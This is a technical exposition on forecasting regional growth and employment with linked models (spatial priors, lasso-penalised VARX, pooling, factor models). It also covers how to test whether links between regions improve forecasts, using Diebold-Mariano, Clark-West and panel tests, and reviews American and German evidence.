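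Another approach changes the prior means. *A spatial prior for Bayesian vector autoregressive models* (Lesage and Krivelyova, 1999) proposes a prior that relies on neighbours' past growth and ignores a region's own. In a simple version for three regions in a row, North, Centre and South, the prior mean for Centre's growth would be the average of North's and South's past growth. The data can still move the coefficients away from their prior means.

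LeSage and Cashell (2015), in *A comparison of vector autoregressive forecasting performance*, tested this spatial prior against the Minnesota prior on personal income in the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia. A VAR for 49 regions has 2,401 coefficients for each lag, so it needs strong restrictions. Over horizons of one to six quarters, the Minnesota prior gave better forecasts at the shorter horizons and the spatial prior at the longer ones. LeSage and Cashell therefore proposed a hybrid that uses both a region's own growth and its neighbours' growth, which seems more sensible for most regional data than ignoring a region's own past. They compared two priors for a linked system, so their results don't show that either one beats separate AR models.

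### Dropping links with a penalty

The Minnesota prior makes coefficients small but almost never exactly zero. VARX-L, the framework of Nicholson and colleagues, can remove them altogether. It minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

$$\min_{c,\,A,\,B}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big\| y_t - c - \sum_{\ell=1}^{p} A_\ell\, y_{t-\ell} - \sum_{j=1}^{s} B_j\, x_{t-j} \Big\|^2 + \gamma \big( P_y(A) + P_x(B) \big)$$

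The first part is ordinary least squares for all regions together. $P_y$ and $P_x$ measure the size of the regional and signal coefficients, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to penalize large ones. Because the same $\gamma$ applies to all the coefficients, the forecaster first rescales every series to mean 0 and variance 1.

The simplest version, called Basic, uses the lasso penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If the regressors are uncorrelated, the lasso moves every estimate towards zero by the same amount, $\gamma/(2T)$, and stops at zero. With 80 quarters and $\gamma = 24$, that amount is 0.15. An estimate of 0.30 becomes 0.15 and an estimate of 0.10 becomes 0, so the weaker link drops out. A Minnesota prior that halves both would leave 0.15 and 0.05.

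The other versions group coefficients, so that whole sets of them drop out together:

| Version | Coefficients that drop out together |
|---|---|
| Basic | None; each one drops out separately |
| Lag Group | All regional coefficients at one lag, or one signal's effects on every region at one lag |
| Own/Other Group | At each lag, all own coefficients or all links between regions; signals as in Lag Group |
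| Sparse Lag and Sparse Own/Other | The same groups, but single coefficients can drop out too |
| Endogenous-First | In each equation, signals at a lag can stay only if regional coefficients at that lag stay |

For the Own/Other version, the penalty on the regional coefficients is

$$P_y(A) = \sqrt{K} \sum_{\ell=1}^{p} \| A_\ell^{\text{own}} \| + \sqrt{K(K-1)} \sum_{\ell=1}^{p} \| A_\ell^{\text{other}} \|$$

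where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared coefficients in the group. The square roots in front adjust for group size, since ten regions have 10 own coefficients and 90 links at each lag.

Nicholson and colleagues recommend the Lag Group and Sparse Lag Group versions for closely related series, such as unemployment rates by state. That makes sense for choosing lags, but Lag Group can't drop the links between regions at a given lag without also dropping each region's own coefficient. Own/Other is the more natural choice for a forecaster who wants to know whether the links help.

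#### Choosing the penalty

The forecaster chooses $\gamma$ by rolling validation, which imitates real forecasting:

1. Divide the data into three equal periods.
2. Find the smallest $\gamma$ that sets every coefficient to zero, and make a list of about ten values from there down to 1/25 of it.
3. For each value, fit the model to the first period and forecast the target quarter. Add one quarter of data and repeat until the end of the second period.
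4. Keep the value with the lowest MSFE, and use the third period only to test the forecasts.

Ordinary cross-validation, which leaves out random blocks of data, would fit the model partly to quarters after the one it is predicting. The rolling method avoids this, but with 84 quarters it fits the first models to only 28 observations and chooses among the ten penalties using about 28 forecasts. For forecasts a year ahead, Nicholson and colleagues fit direct regressions and choose a separate penalty.

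#### Results on American and Canadian data

The table shows each method's MSFE divided by that of the sample mean. It covers the three tests with exogenous variables in which Nicholson and colleagues also tried AIC and BIC.

| Method | 20 US series, one quarter | Four quarters | 40 US series, one quarter | Four quarters | 4 Canadian series, one quarter | Four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
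| Basic | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Lag Group | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Own/Other Group | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Sparse Lag Group | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Factor model | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 1.02 |

The penalised models forecast clearly better than the alternatives one quarter ahead. In the 20-series system, Own/Other had an MSFE about 18 percent below that of the VARX with lags chosen by BIC. The Basic version was almost as good, although it set 91 percent of its 3,200 lag coefficients to zero. One year ahead, no method beat the sample mean by more than about 4 percent on the American data. For Canada, adding American data to the Sparse Lag Group model lowered its MSFE by about 3 percent one quarter ahead and 5 percent one year ahead.

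Shrinking towards a random walk also worked when the 20 American series were left untransformed. Own/Other's MSFE was 0.82 times that of a random walk one quarter ahead and 0.95 times four quarters ahead. The Bayesian VAR's ratios were 1.35 and 1.01.

The Bayesian VAR in these tests had a single tightness setting, so a Minnesota prior with a separate $\lambda_2$ might have done better. The tests are good evidence for shrinkage, but they don't show how much of the gain came from links between series, because they didn't include separate AR models with the same kind of penalty.

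#### HLag

HLag, a related method for VARs that Nicholson developed with Wilms, Bien and Matteson, uses overlapping groups to choose lag lengths. Its simplest penalty is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{\ell=1}^{p} \big\| A_i^{(\ell:p)} \big\|$$

where $A_i^{(\ell:p)}$ contains every coefficient in region $i$'s equation from lag $\ell$ to the longest lag, $p$. With four lags, the coefficients at lag 4 appear in all four terms of the inner sum and those at lag 1 in only one. Long lags therefore cost more, and dropping a group removes a lag together with all longer ones. Each equation ends up with its own maximum lag.

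A more flexible version gives every pair of regions its own maximum lag, so North's equation could have four lags of North, one of South and none of a third region. The forecaster chooses one penalty instead of searching over hundreds of lag combinations. But HLag can't skip lags, so it can't keep a seasonal lag without allowing all the shorter ones.

### Pooling without spillovers

Data from one region can help estimate another region's coefficients even if no region's growth helps predict another's. Suppose growth in each of ten regions depends only on its own past, with a coefficient of 0.5 everywhere. South's past growth doesn't help forecast North's growth, but growth fades at the same rate in both regions, so South's data can help estimate North's coefficient. Combining data from different regions in this way is called pooling.

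Pooling is most valuable in short samples. With 20 annual observations, estimating one region's lag coefficient adds about 5 percent to its expected squared forecast error. Estimating a single coefficient from all ten regions reduces this increase to about 0.5 percent if their shocks are independent. With 80 quarters, pooling reduces it from 1.25 to about 0.13 percent, a gain that hardly justifies the effort. Correlated shocks make the gain smaller because regions that move together provide less separate information.

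Forcing the coefficients to be equal is risky if the regions differ. If North's true coefficient is 0.3 and the pooled one is 0.5, the difference adds about 4.4 percent to North's expected squared error. Full pooling then forecasts North about as well as separate estimation does with 20 observations, and clearly worse with 80.

Partial pooling is usually safer. It uses the same shrinkage formula, but $m$ is the average coefficient across regions and $v$ is the spread of the true coefficients around it. The forecaster can estimate $v$ from the separate regressions. If the ten estimates have a standard deviation of 0.12 and typical standard errors of 0.10, the true spread is about $\sqrt{0.12^2 - 0.10^2} = 0.07$. Each region's shrunken estimate then lies about 30 percent of the way from the average to its own estimate.

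#### Country models with a shared prior

*Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* applies this idea to 189 countries. The International Labour Organization uses the software to forecast these countries' labour markets. Each country has its own VAR for GDP and the unemployment, employment and labour force participation rates, with annual data from 1991 to 2024. The model pools coefficients across countries but doesn't include spillovers, because no country's equations contain lagged values of another country's variables.

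Let $Y_c$ be country $c$'s data and $X_c$ its regressors. Given a global coefficient matrix $A$ and a matrix $V$ that describes how far countries can differ from it, the average estimate for country $c$ is

$$\bar A_c = \left( X_c'X_c + V^{-1} \right)^{-1} \left( X_c'Y_c + V^{-1} A \right)$$

A country with little data has a small $X_c'X_c$, so its coefficients stay close to the global ones. The software also estimates $A$ and $V$, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide in advance how much to pool. The software in turn shrinks $A$ towards a random walk or the coefficients from a single regression on all countries' data.

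Exogenous variables enter each country's equations as extra regressors, and their coefficients also have a shared prior. In the example, these variables are dummies for 2008, 2020 and 2021, whose future values are all zero. An oil price would need an assumed future path, and the margins of error would not include the uncertainty about that path. The errors are also modeled as independent across countries given the coefficients, so the margin of error for a group total would be too narrow if shocks are positively correlated across countries.

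In *bpvars vignette*, Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak compared this partial pooling with models in which all countries in a group have identical coefficients. They made 14 one-year-ahead forecasts, starting with 20 years of data. Across all countries, the forecast distributions from partial pooling fitted the outcomes better for all four variables. The table gives the identical-coefficient models' MSFEs for Poland divided by those from partial pooling, calculated from the published root mean squared forecast errors.

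| Variable | Groups by geography | Groups by income |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.43 | 2.01 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Employment rate | 2.77 | 9.65 |
| Participation rate | 9.02 | 24.56 |

The vignette's text describes every ratio as above one, but three are well below it. Using identical coefficients improved the forecasts of Polish unemployment but made the participation forecasts much worse, probably partly because the countries in a group also had to share a constant, although their normal participation rates differ. A regional forecaster who pools lag coefficients should let each region keep its own constant. The test didn't include completely separate country VARs, so it doesn't show how much the shared prior improved the forecasts.

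#### Pooling towards neighbours

Olayinka and Nandram (2026), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference for Multiple Series with Correlated Spatial Priors*, compared separate and pooled models for forecasting average hourly earnings in 20 Californian metropolitan areas, using annual data for 2003 to 2024. They fitted an AR model with one lag to each area and either estimated the coefficients separately, pooled them towards a common average, or pooled them towards those of neighbouring areas.

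For the ten areas with published point forecasts, pooling towards the common average cut the mean squared error by about two thirds compared with separate models. Pooling towards neighbours was about 6 percent worse than pooling towards the common average. Olayinka and Nandram report that pooling towards neighbours lowered the root error by a median of 30.8 percent across all 20 areas, but their measure includes the spread of the forecast distribution as well as the error of the point forecast. Pooling towards neighbours mostly narrowed the distributions rather than improving the point forecasts. All of these forecasts are for 2024, and one year is not enough to rank the methods. Still, a large gain over separate models is expected with about 20 observations per area.

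### Panel VARs and factor models

Canova and Ciccarelli's general panel VAR for groups of countries has too many coefficients to estimate freely. The bpvars model, also a panel VAR, leaves out spillovers between countries. Canova and Ciccarelli keep the spillovers but build every coefficient from a few components, such as one common to all countries and one specific to each country.

Researchers can also use the data to help choose the restrictions. Khumpradith (2023), in *Essays in Macroeconomic Interdependence, Business Cycles and Nowcasting in a Multi-Country Context*, used a prior that gives some probability to a pair of countries having no spillovers between them, uncorrelated shocks, or equal coefficients. In the G7 from 1999 to 2018, spillovers and correlated shocks mattered a great deal, while equal coefficients had little support. This method forecast inflation better than Canova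 and Ciccarelli's, particularly at short horizons. But in a separate test on current-quarter GDP in the four largest European economies, single-country models beat multi-country ones for almost every country.

Factor models replace the many links with a few common movements. With one factor $f_t$, growth in region $i$ is

$$y_{it} = c_i + g_i f_t + e_{it}$$

where $g_i$ is the region's sensitivity to the factor. The forecaster usually estimates $f_t$ by principal components, which find the weighted average of the regions that accounts for as much of their combined variation as possible. Each region's forecasting equation then needs only a constant, its own lag and the lagged factor. That is three coefficients, as with a neighbour average, but here the data determine the weights.

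Common factors work well when one driver moves most regions, and forecasters have used them for provincial output, but they are poor at capturing local links. If South affects only North, the link contributes little to the combined variation of ten regions, so the factor will mostly fail to capture it. The weak results in Nicholson and colleagues' tests may also be partly due to the test design, which kept enough factors to explain 95 percent of the variance. That is probably too many.

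### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how much data each region has, how many regions there are and how alike they are. The table gives rough starting points.

| Data per region | Regions | Similarity | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years, annual | Several or many | Similar coefficients | AR models with separate constants and partly pooled lag coefficients |
| 20 years, annual | Any number | Different coefficients | Separate AR models, perhaps with one national signal |
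| 80 quarters | 2 to 4 | Either | VARX with a Minnesota prior and a separate $\lambda_2$ |
| 80 quarters | 10 or more | Closest links between neighbours | Spatial prior or neighbour averages |
| 80 quarters | 10 or more | Mostly move with the nation | Own lags plus one factor or national signal |
| 240 months | 10 or more | Either | VARX-L with the Own/Other grouping, or a Minnesota prior |

A model can combine pooling with spillovers. With 80 quarters of data and ten similar regions, for example, a forecaster could include the average of neighbouring regions in each region's equations and partly pool the coefficients across regions.

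The separate AR models in any comparison should get the same shrinkage or pooling as the linked model. With a Minnesota prior, this means setting $\lambda_2$ to zero and choosing $\lambda_1$ again. Otherwise the linked model may forecast better only because its own-lag coefficients are better estimated.

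## Testing whether regional links improve forecasts

The break-even calculation shows whether links between regions are worth trying. Finding out whether they help requires comparing forecasts made with and without them. Because an outside signal can provide some of the same information as the links, the comparison needs four models: separate AR models, separate regional models with the signal, a VAR that links the regions but has no signal, and a VARX with both.

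Suppose the four models have the following MSFEs one quarter ahead, averaged over the regions and divided by that of the AR models:

| | No links | Links | Reduction from links |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 1.00 | 0.94 | 6% |
| Signal | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1% |

Regional links are fairly useful to a forecaster who has no signal, but they add little once the signal is in the model. Almost all of the VARX's 11 percent gain over the AR models comes from the signal.

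The separate regional models with the signal are therefore the right benchmark for judging the links. The AR models are still necessary, because adding the signal may make forecasts worse if the signal is hard to predict. If the MSFEs relative to the AR models were 1.10 with the signal alone and 1.05 with the signal and the links, the links would appear to help, but the AR models would still forecast better.

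Pesaran and colleagues compared their global VAR against random walks and one-lag AR models, with and without a drift or trend. These are sensible tests of the whole model, but they can't isolate the effect of links between countries, because the global VAR also uses several domestic variables that the benchmarks lack. Schanne's German study comes closer to the four-model design because it compares models that use the same indicator, with and without regional links.

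### Rolling-origin tests

A rolling-origin test repeats the forecaster's work at a series of past dates. With 100 quarters of data, the forecaster might start at quarter 60 and proceed as follows:

1. Collect the data as published by that date, including the signal and any revisions then available.
2. Choose the lags, and any spatial weights or shrinkage, for each of the four models using only those data.
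3. Estimate the models, forecast the signal, and forecast every region at each horizon.
4. Move forward one quarter and repeat.
5. Compare all the forecasts with the same release of the outcomes, such as the first published figure or the figure a year later.

This gives 40 forecasts one quarter ahead and 37 four quarters ahead. The models should use the same transformations, estimation periods and information dates. Their lags can differ, but each model should use the same lag selection rule and maximum lag.

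The estimation window can either expand, reaching 99 quarters for the last model, or stay fixed at the latest 60. A fixed window discards old data that may no longer be relevant, but it also keeps estimation error high. Nine extra coefficients add about 15 percent of the error variance with 60 quarters and 9 percent with 99. A test with a short fixed window can therefore reject links that would help a forecaster who uses all the data. The test should use the same window that the forecaster plans to use.

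### The Diebold-Mariano test

An MSFE ratio of 0.94 may be luck. Diebold and Mariano proposed a test in 1995 that treats the difference in squared errors as a time series. For one region, let $d_t = e_{1t}^2 - e_{2t}^2$, where $e_{1t}$ is the error of the model without links and $e_{2t}$ that of the model with them. The statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V / N}}, \qquad \hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1} \hat\gamma_j$$

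where $\bar d$ is the average difference over $N$ forecasts, $\hat\gamma_0$ is its sample variance and $\hat\gamma_j$ is its covariance with its own value $j$ quarters earlier. When the usual large-sample theory applies, a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test.

Regional samples are usually too short for this test to detect modest gains. Suppose the two models' errors are normal, independent over time and correlated with each other at 0.97. With 40 forecasts for one region, the difference between 1.00 and 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.076 and a statistic of 0.8. The difference between 0.90 and 0.89 has a standard error of about 0.069 and a statistic of 0.15. Reaching 1.645 would take about 43 years of quarterly forecasts in the first case and more than 1,200 years in the second. An insignificant result is therefore weak evidence that the links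 are useless. Reporting the gain with its margin of error is more informative. In the second case, the range is about −0.12 to 0.14.

#### Overlapping errors

Four-quarter-ahead forecasts made one quarter apart have three quarterly shocks in common, so their errors are correlated. The covariances in $\hat V$ account for this. If the differences have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at lags of one, two and three quarters, the correct standard error is twice what it would be if they were independent.

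These covariances are hard to estimate from 37 forecasts. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that $\hat V$ is often negative in samples of realistic size, which makes the statistic impossible to calculate. Giving the longer lags less weight, as the Newey-West estimator does, prevents negative estimates. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2015) recommends critical values that allow for the imprecision of the variance estimate, and finds that tests using them have the right rejection rate even in small samples.

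Persistence in $d_t$ can also come from long periods in which one model does better. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024), Coroneo and Iacone show that as persistence increases, real differences become harder to detect. Beyond a certain point, the test also rejects equal accuracy when it is true. The forecaster should plot $d_t$ before relying on the test.

### Whether links exist and whether they help

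The Diebold-Mariano test has another problem here because the models are nested, meaning that the model without links is a special case of the model with them. If all the link coefficients are zero, the two models have identical errors once the coefficients are known. The difference between their errors and the variance of that difference therefore both shrink to zero in large samples, and the usual normal critical values no longer apply.

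The larger model is also at a disadvantage, because it has to estimate coefficients that are really zero. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this. Let $\hat y_{1t}$ and $\hat y_{2t}$ be the forecasts for period $t$ without and with links. The difference in squared errors is

$$e_{1t}^2 - e_{2t}^2 = -2e_{1t}(\hat y_{1t} - \hat y_{2t}) - (\hat y_{1t} - \hat y_{2t})^2$$

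If the links don't exist, the first term should average about zero, but the second is never positive. Clark and West therefore add the squared gap between the forecasts back:

$$f_t = e_{1t}^2 - \left[e_{2t}^2 - (\hat y_{1t} - \hat y_{2t})^2\right]$$

The forecaster divides the average of $f_t$ by its standard error and rejects the hypothesis of no links if the result exceeds 1.282 at the 10 percent level or 1.645 at the 5 percent level. In 48 sets of simulations with no true gain, a nominal 10 percent test typically rejected about 8 percent of the time with the adjustment and less than 1 percent of the time without it.

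In the example with the signal, a correlation of 0.97 between the errors implies an average squared gap of about 0.054 between the forecasts. The adjusted difference is then 0.064, compared with an actual difference of 0.01, and the statistic is about 0.9 instead of 0.15. With more data, the Clark-West test could easily show a significant link even if the actual gain stayed at 1 percent. The adjusted figure does not measure forecast accuracy, because real forecasts contain estimation error.

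Clark and McCracken (2012), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, separate these two questions with a simple example. Suppose growth has an unknown mean $\mu$ and shocks with variance $\sigma^2$. One forecaster always predicts zero, and another predicts the average of the last $T$ observations. Predicting zero adds $\mu^2$ to the expected squared error and estimating the mean adds $\sigma^2/T$, so the forecasts are equally accurate when

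$$\mu^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

The mean is not zero, but estimating it brings no benefit. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a fixed window of 40 quarters, the break-even value of $\mu^2$ is 0.025. It falls to about 0.017 if the window expands from 40 to 80 quarters during the test. Similarly, estimating a weak link between regions may not improve forecasts, even if the link is real.

Clark and McCracken propose a bootstrap to test whether two estimated models forecast equally well. It finds critical values by simulating many artificial datasets in which the models are equally accurate, and it works with fixed or expanding windows. Giacomini and White's earlier approach uses a rolling window of fixed length so that estimation error doesn't disappear as the test period grows.

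The Clark-West test also has practical limits in a multi-region comparison. Its theory covers models estimated by least squares and, at longer horizons, direct forecasts, but forecasters usually produce longer-horizon VARX forecasts by iteration. The models must also be nested, meaning that one is a special case of the other. An AR model with four lags is not nested in a VARX with one lag, so the forecaster would have to add the missing own lags to the VARX before using the test.

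An out-of-sample test may add little to an ordinary coefficient test if the only question is whether regional links exist. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* shows that, with an expanding window, a test comparing forecasts from nested models is equivalent in large samples to one based on Wald statistics, which measure how far estimated coefficients are from zero. The main reason to run a rolling-origin test is to measure how well the estimated model forecasts.

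### Testing many regions together

Combining the regions gives the test more data, but much less than the number of forecasts suggests. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, average the differences in squared errors across all regions in each period and then apply the Diebold-Mariano test to that one series:

$$\bar d_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d_{it}$$

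Their test allows for any pattern of dependence between regions in the same period. But it treats the forecasts as given, so it does not solve the problem of nested models.

Suppose the links reduce the mean squared forecast error in each of ten regions from 1.00 to 0.94. If the differences in squared errors were independent across regions, averaging over the ten regions would reduce the standard error from 0.076 for a single region to 0.024 and raise the test statistic from 0.8 to 2.5. If the differences had a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of regions, the standard error would be 0.056 and the statistic 1.1. Even with a hundred regions, the standard error would be 0.054. When common shocks affect all regions, adding test periods helps much more than adding regions.

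Pesaran and colleagues had only eight test quarters, so they pooled countries in a panel version of the Diebold-Mariano test. Their formula assumes that differences in forecast accuracy are independent across countries, which probably makes the results look more significant than they are. Schanne's panel test has a similar weakness. It adds up the statistics for ten regions and six versions of each indicator, then divides the sum by the square root of 60. For year-ahead unemployment forecasts, adding rainfall gave a value of 9.5, although Schanne called the improvement "quantitatively marginal". If each pair of the 60 statistics had a correlation of 0.5, 9.5 would be no more unusual than 1.7 in an ordinary test.

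In simulations by Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020, *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*), tests that allowed only for correlation between nearby units rejected equal forecast accuracy far too often when common shocks affected every unit, and larger samples did not help. A test that allowed for any correlation between units within a period generally worked well with more than about 30 periods.

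#### Averages that hide losses

An average MSFE ratio can hide regions where the links make forecasts worse. If the links reduce the MSFE by 20 percent in two regions and raise it by 3 percent in the other eight, the average ratio is 0.984, which indicates an improvement even though forecasts are worse in most regions. Averaging the raw MSFEs can be even more misleading, because one volatile region may dominate the result. The forecaster should therefore publish the ratio for every region and could use the links only where they help, provided that those regions are chosen using data from an earlier period.

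Akgun and colleagues compared the growth forecasts of the OECD and the IMF for 29 countries between 1998 and 2016. On average, their absolute errors differed by only 0.003 percentage points, but the IMF's were 0.047 points smaller for the G7 countries and the OECD's were 0.011 points smaller for the others. Testing forecasts separately for groups chosen in advance, such as industrial and rural regions, can detect differences that cancel out in the average.

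The relative accuracy of forecasts can also change over time. Qu and colleagues mostly found no significant difference in accuracy between the growth forecasts of the IMF and those of private forecasters, except at the peak of the financial crisis in 2008, when the IMF did better. Links between regions might likewise improve forecasts only in recessions.

Testing every region separately also produces false discoveries. Akgun and colleagues compared squared errors country by country and found significant differences at the 10 percent level for Belgium, Spain and Hungary. Chance alone would produce about three such results in 29 tests. A simple but strict remedy is to divide the overall significance level by the number of tests. With ten regions and an overall level of 5 percent, each test would use a level of 0.5 percent.

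### Scores for joint probability forecasts

The MSFE measures only the accuracy of point forecasts, so it can't show how well a model describes the risk of several regions slumping together, which depends on shocks that are correlated across regions. A forecaster who publishes margins of error for a total across regions, or the probability of a joint recession, should also score the joint probability forecast.

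The log score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. For a normal forecast it is

$$\text{LS} = -\frac{1}{2}\left[K\log(2\pi) + \log|\hat\Sigma| + e'\hat\Sigma^{-1}e\right]$$

where $e$ contains the regions' forecast errors and $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the forecast distribution. Higher scores are better.

In the original example, the forecasts were 1.5 percent for North and 0.7 percent for South, and growth turned out to be 1.9 and 1.0 percent. If both forecast variances are 1, the score is −1.96 with a correlation of zero and −1.70 with a correlation of 0.6, although the squared errors are the same in both cases. Assuming a positive correlation can lower the score when the errors have opposite signs. With errors of 1 and −1, the score is −2.84 with no correlation and −4.11 with a correlation of 0.6. If the true correlation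 is 0.6, including it raises the score by 0.22 per quarter on average. With ten regions and the same correlation between every pair, the average gain is 3.2, but the forecaster has to estimate 45 correlations to get it.

Such a gain doesn't require lagged links, because the forecaster can fit separate AR models and then estimate the covariance of their residuals. A fair test therefore uses a full covariance matrix for all four models. Otherwise, the joint model may score better just because its software reports the correlations.

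A single outcome that the model considered nearly impossible can ruin an average log score, as the spring of 2020 would. The energy score is less sensitive to such outcomes and needs only simulated draws from the forecast:

$$\text{ES} = E\|Y - y\| - \frac{1}{2}E\|Y - Y'\|$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the distance between two sets of regional growth rates. Lower scores are better. The energy score often changes little when the correlations are wrong, so the forecaster should also score the forecast distribution for the regional total. The forecaster can test differences in any of these scores by using them in place of squared errors in the Diebold-Mariano formula.

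### Signs of a misleading comparison

Several mistakes can make the links look better than they are:

- The test uses the signal's actual future values. The forecaster can check for this by looking for signal data published after the forecast date.
- The models forecast different units. If one forecasts quarterly growth and the other annualised growth, which is about four times as large, their MSFEs will differ by a factor of about 16 even if they are equally accurate.
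- The benchmark uses a different transformation. Schanne's linked models had errors about 9 percent smaller than a VAR in levels for unemployment three months ahead, but only 2 percent smaller than a VAR in differences, which is how Schanne had estimated the linked models.
- Only the joint model has the signal, shrinkage or pandemic adjustment.
- The forecaster chose the lags, weights or regions using data from the test period. Suppose ten versions of the joint model are no better than the benchmark, and their estimated gains are independent with a standard error of 0.07. The best version will appear to reduce the MSFE by about 0.11 on average.
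- The gain depends on a few quarters. If it disappears without 2009 or 2020, the average says little about ordinary years.

Versions of the same model usually make similar errors, so searching among them inflates the gain by less than in the calculation with ten independent versions. The safest solution is still to choose one version using an earlier period and test it once on a later period. With 40 test quarters, the forecaster might use the first 20 to choose and the last 20 to test, though the standard error of the final comparison would be about 40 percent larger than with all 40.

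## Evidence from regional employment and unemployment

Monthly labour-market figures offer the best data for testing links between regions. The cleanest test covers ten German regions, where including these links in the model cut the average forecast error by 1 to 7 percent. Some other studies report much larger gains, but their benchmarks often also differ from the linked model in other ways.

### American states and cities

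*The information content of regional employment data for forecasting aggregate conditions* (Hernandez-Murillo and Owyang, 2004) compares forecasts of national employment from a linked model of US regions with those from an AR model of the national total. Two years ahead, the regional model's MSFE was 70 percent lower, one of the largest gains. But the AR model lacked both the regional data and the links between regions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the links contributed.

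Engemann and colleagues separated the two for the Federal Reserve's Eighth District, which they approximated by seven whole states, including Illinois, Missouri and Tennessee. They used monthly payroll employment from January 1990 to December 2007 and re-estimated each model on a rolling window of 13 years. Four models forecast the District's total employment up to about two years ahead:

- an AR model of the total
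- separate AR models for the seven states, with the forecasts added up
- a VAR of the seven states
- a space-time autoregression of the seven states

At very short horizons, the separate AR models were about as accurate as the VAR and the space-time model. At longer horizons, leaving out the links between states raised the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) by up to 90 percent. Weights based on the distance between the states' centres worked better than border weights, perhaps because border weights leave out trade between states that don't share a border.

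These results are impressive, but the test was short. The 13-year window left only the 60 months from 2003 to 2007 for testing, which cover two and a half non-overlapping two-year periods and no recession. The target was the District total, so the results don't show whether the links improved the forecast for any one state.

#### How BIC changed the comparison

Engemann and colleagues used BIC to choose the lags on the first window and then kept them fixed. This gave three lags for the AR models and the space-time model but only one for the VAR. The table shows how these lag lengths affect estimation error one month ahead, assuming that every equation has a constant and each state is estimated separately.

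| Model of seven states | Lags | Coefficients per equation | $1 + k/T$, 156 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AR models | 3 | 4 | 1.03 |
| Space-time autoregression | 3 | 7 | 1.04 |
| VAR chosen by BIC | 1 | 8 | 1.05 |
| VAR with equal lags | 3 | 22 | 1.14 |

The space-time model's advantage over the VAR depends on the VAR's lag length. BIC limited the VAR to one lag, which left it with barely more coefficients per equation than the space-time model, so using spatial weights reduced the number only slightly. The two models were often similarly accurate, but the space-time model was clearly better when Engemann and colleagues gave the VAR three lags as well. Lag length doesn't affect the comparison with the separate AR models, because they also had three lags.

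#### Cities

The results were less consistent when the regions were cities. For the District's 18 metropolitan areas, the space-time model again beat separate AR models at long horizons, but at shorter horizons it beat them by less and sometimes did worse. The VAR beat the space-time model at most horizons, although each VAR equation had 18 lagged city terms. Distance may be a poor guide to which cities affect each other.

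Engemann and colleagues also forecast each state's urban employment from its cities. The space-time model was the most accurate in about half of the seven states, but it did considerably worse than a simple AR model of the state total in Indiana and Mississippi. They note that the space-time model tended to do worse where BIC chose longer lags.

Months with extreme changes in employment may also have contributed. Employment in Gulfport-Biloxi, Mississippi, fell at an annual rate of 79 percent in September 2005, just after Hurricane Katrina. In Kokomo, Indiana, it fell at an annual rate of 75 percent in July 2003 and rebounded at a rate of 313 percent the next month. A linked model carries such shocks into the forecasts for other cities in the state, where they may not apply.

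### 176 German districts

Schanne and colleagues forecast monthly unemployment in Germany's labour-market districts for 2004, 2005 and 2006, using data up to the previous December for each year. The data began in January 1998, leaving 72 to 96 months for estimating the models. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of actual unemployment, averaged over the districts.

| Model | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | Three-year average |
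|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 6.07 | 10.64 | 8.04 | 8.25 |
| ARIMA | 4.26 | 7.64 | 10.19 | 7.36 |
| Trend, season and business cycle | 4.49 | 8.23 | 8.37 | 7.03 |
| The same, with own lags | 4.83 | 8.16 | 8.21 | 7.07 |
| The same, with lags of bordering districts | 4.01 | 8.14 | 8.51 | 6.89 |
| The same, with distance-weighted lags | 4.08 | 8.20 | 8.32 | 6.87 |

Exponential smoothing averages past values with declining weights, and ARIMA extends an AR model with differencing and past errors. The other four models share the same terms for trend, season and business cycle.

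In 2004, adding lags of the bordering districts cut the average error by about a tenth, from 4.49 to 4.01 percent. In 2005 the gain was only 1 percent, and in 2006 the links made the forecasts slightly worse. Over the three years, the two linked models had errors about 2 percent smaller than the model with only trend, season and cycle.

The linked models use the neighbours' lags in place of a district's own. Schanne and colleagues didn't include both because estimating them together with long lags caused serious computing problems. The test therefore shows that neighbours' past unemployment can substitute for a district's own, but not whether adding it to the district's own would improve the forecasts.

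The years 2005 and 2006 were also unusual. After a labour-market reform in 2005, the unemployment count included former welfare recipients who were able to work, and in some districts officials had to estimate the figures for several months. Errors roughly doubled for most models. The lag-selection procedure kept at least one neighbour lag in about 70 percent of districts for the 2004 and 2005 forecasts. For 2006, the share fell to about 55 percent with border weights and 40 percent with distance weights. The reform probably obscured or changed the earlier relations between districts.

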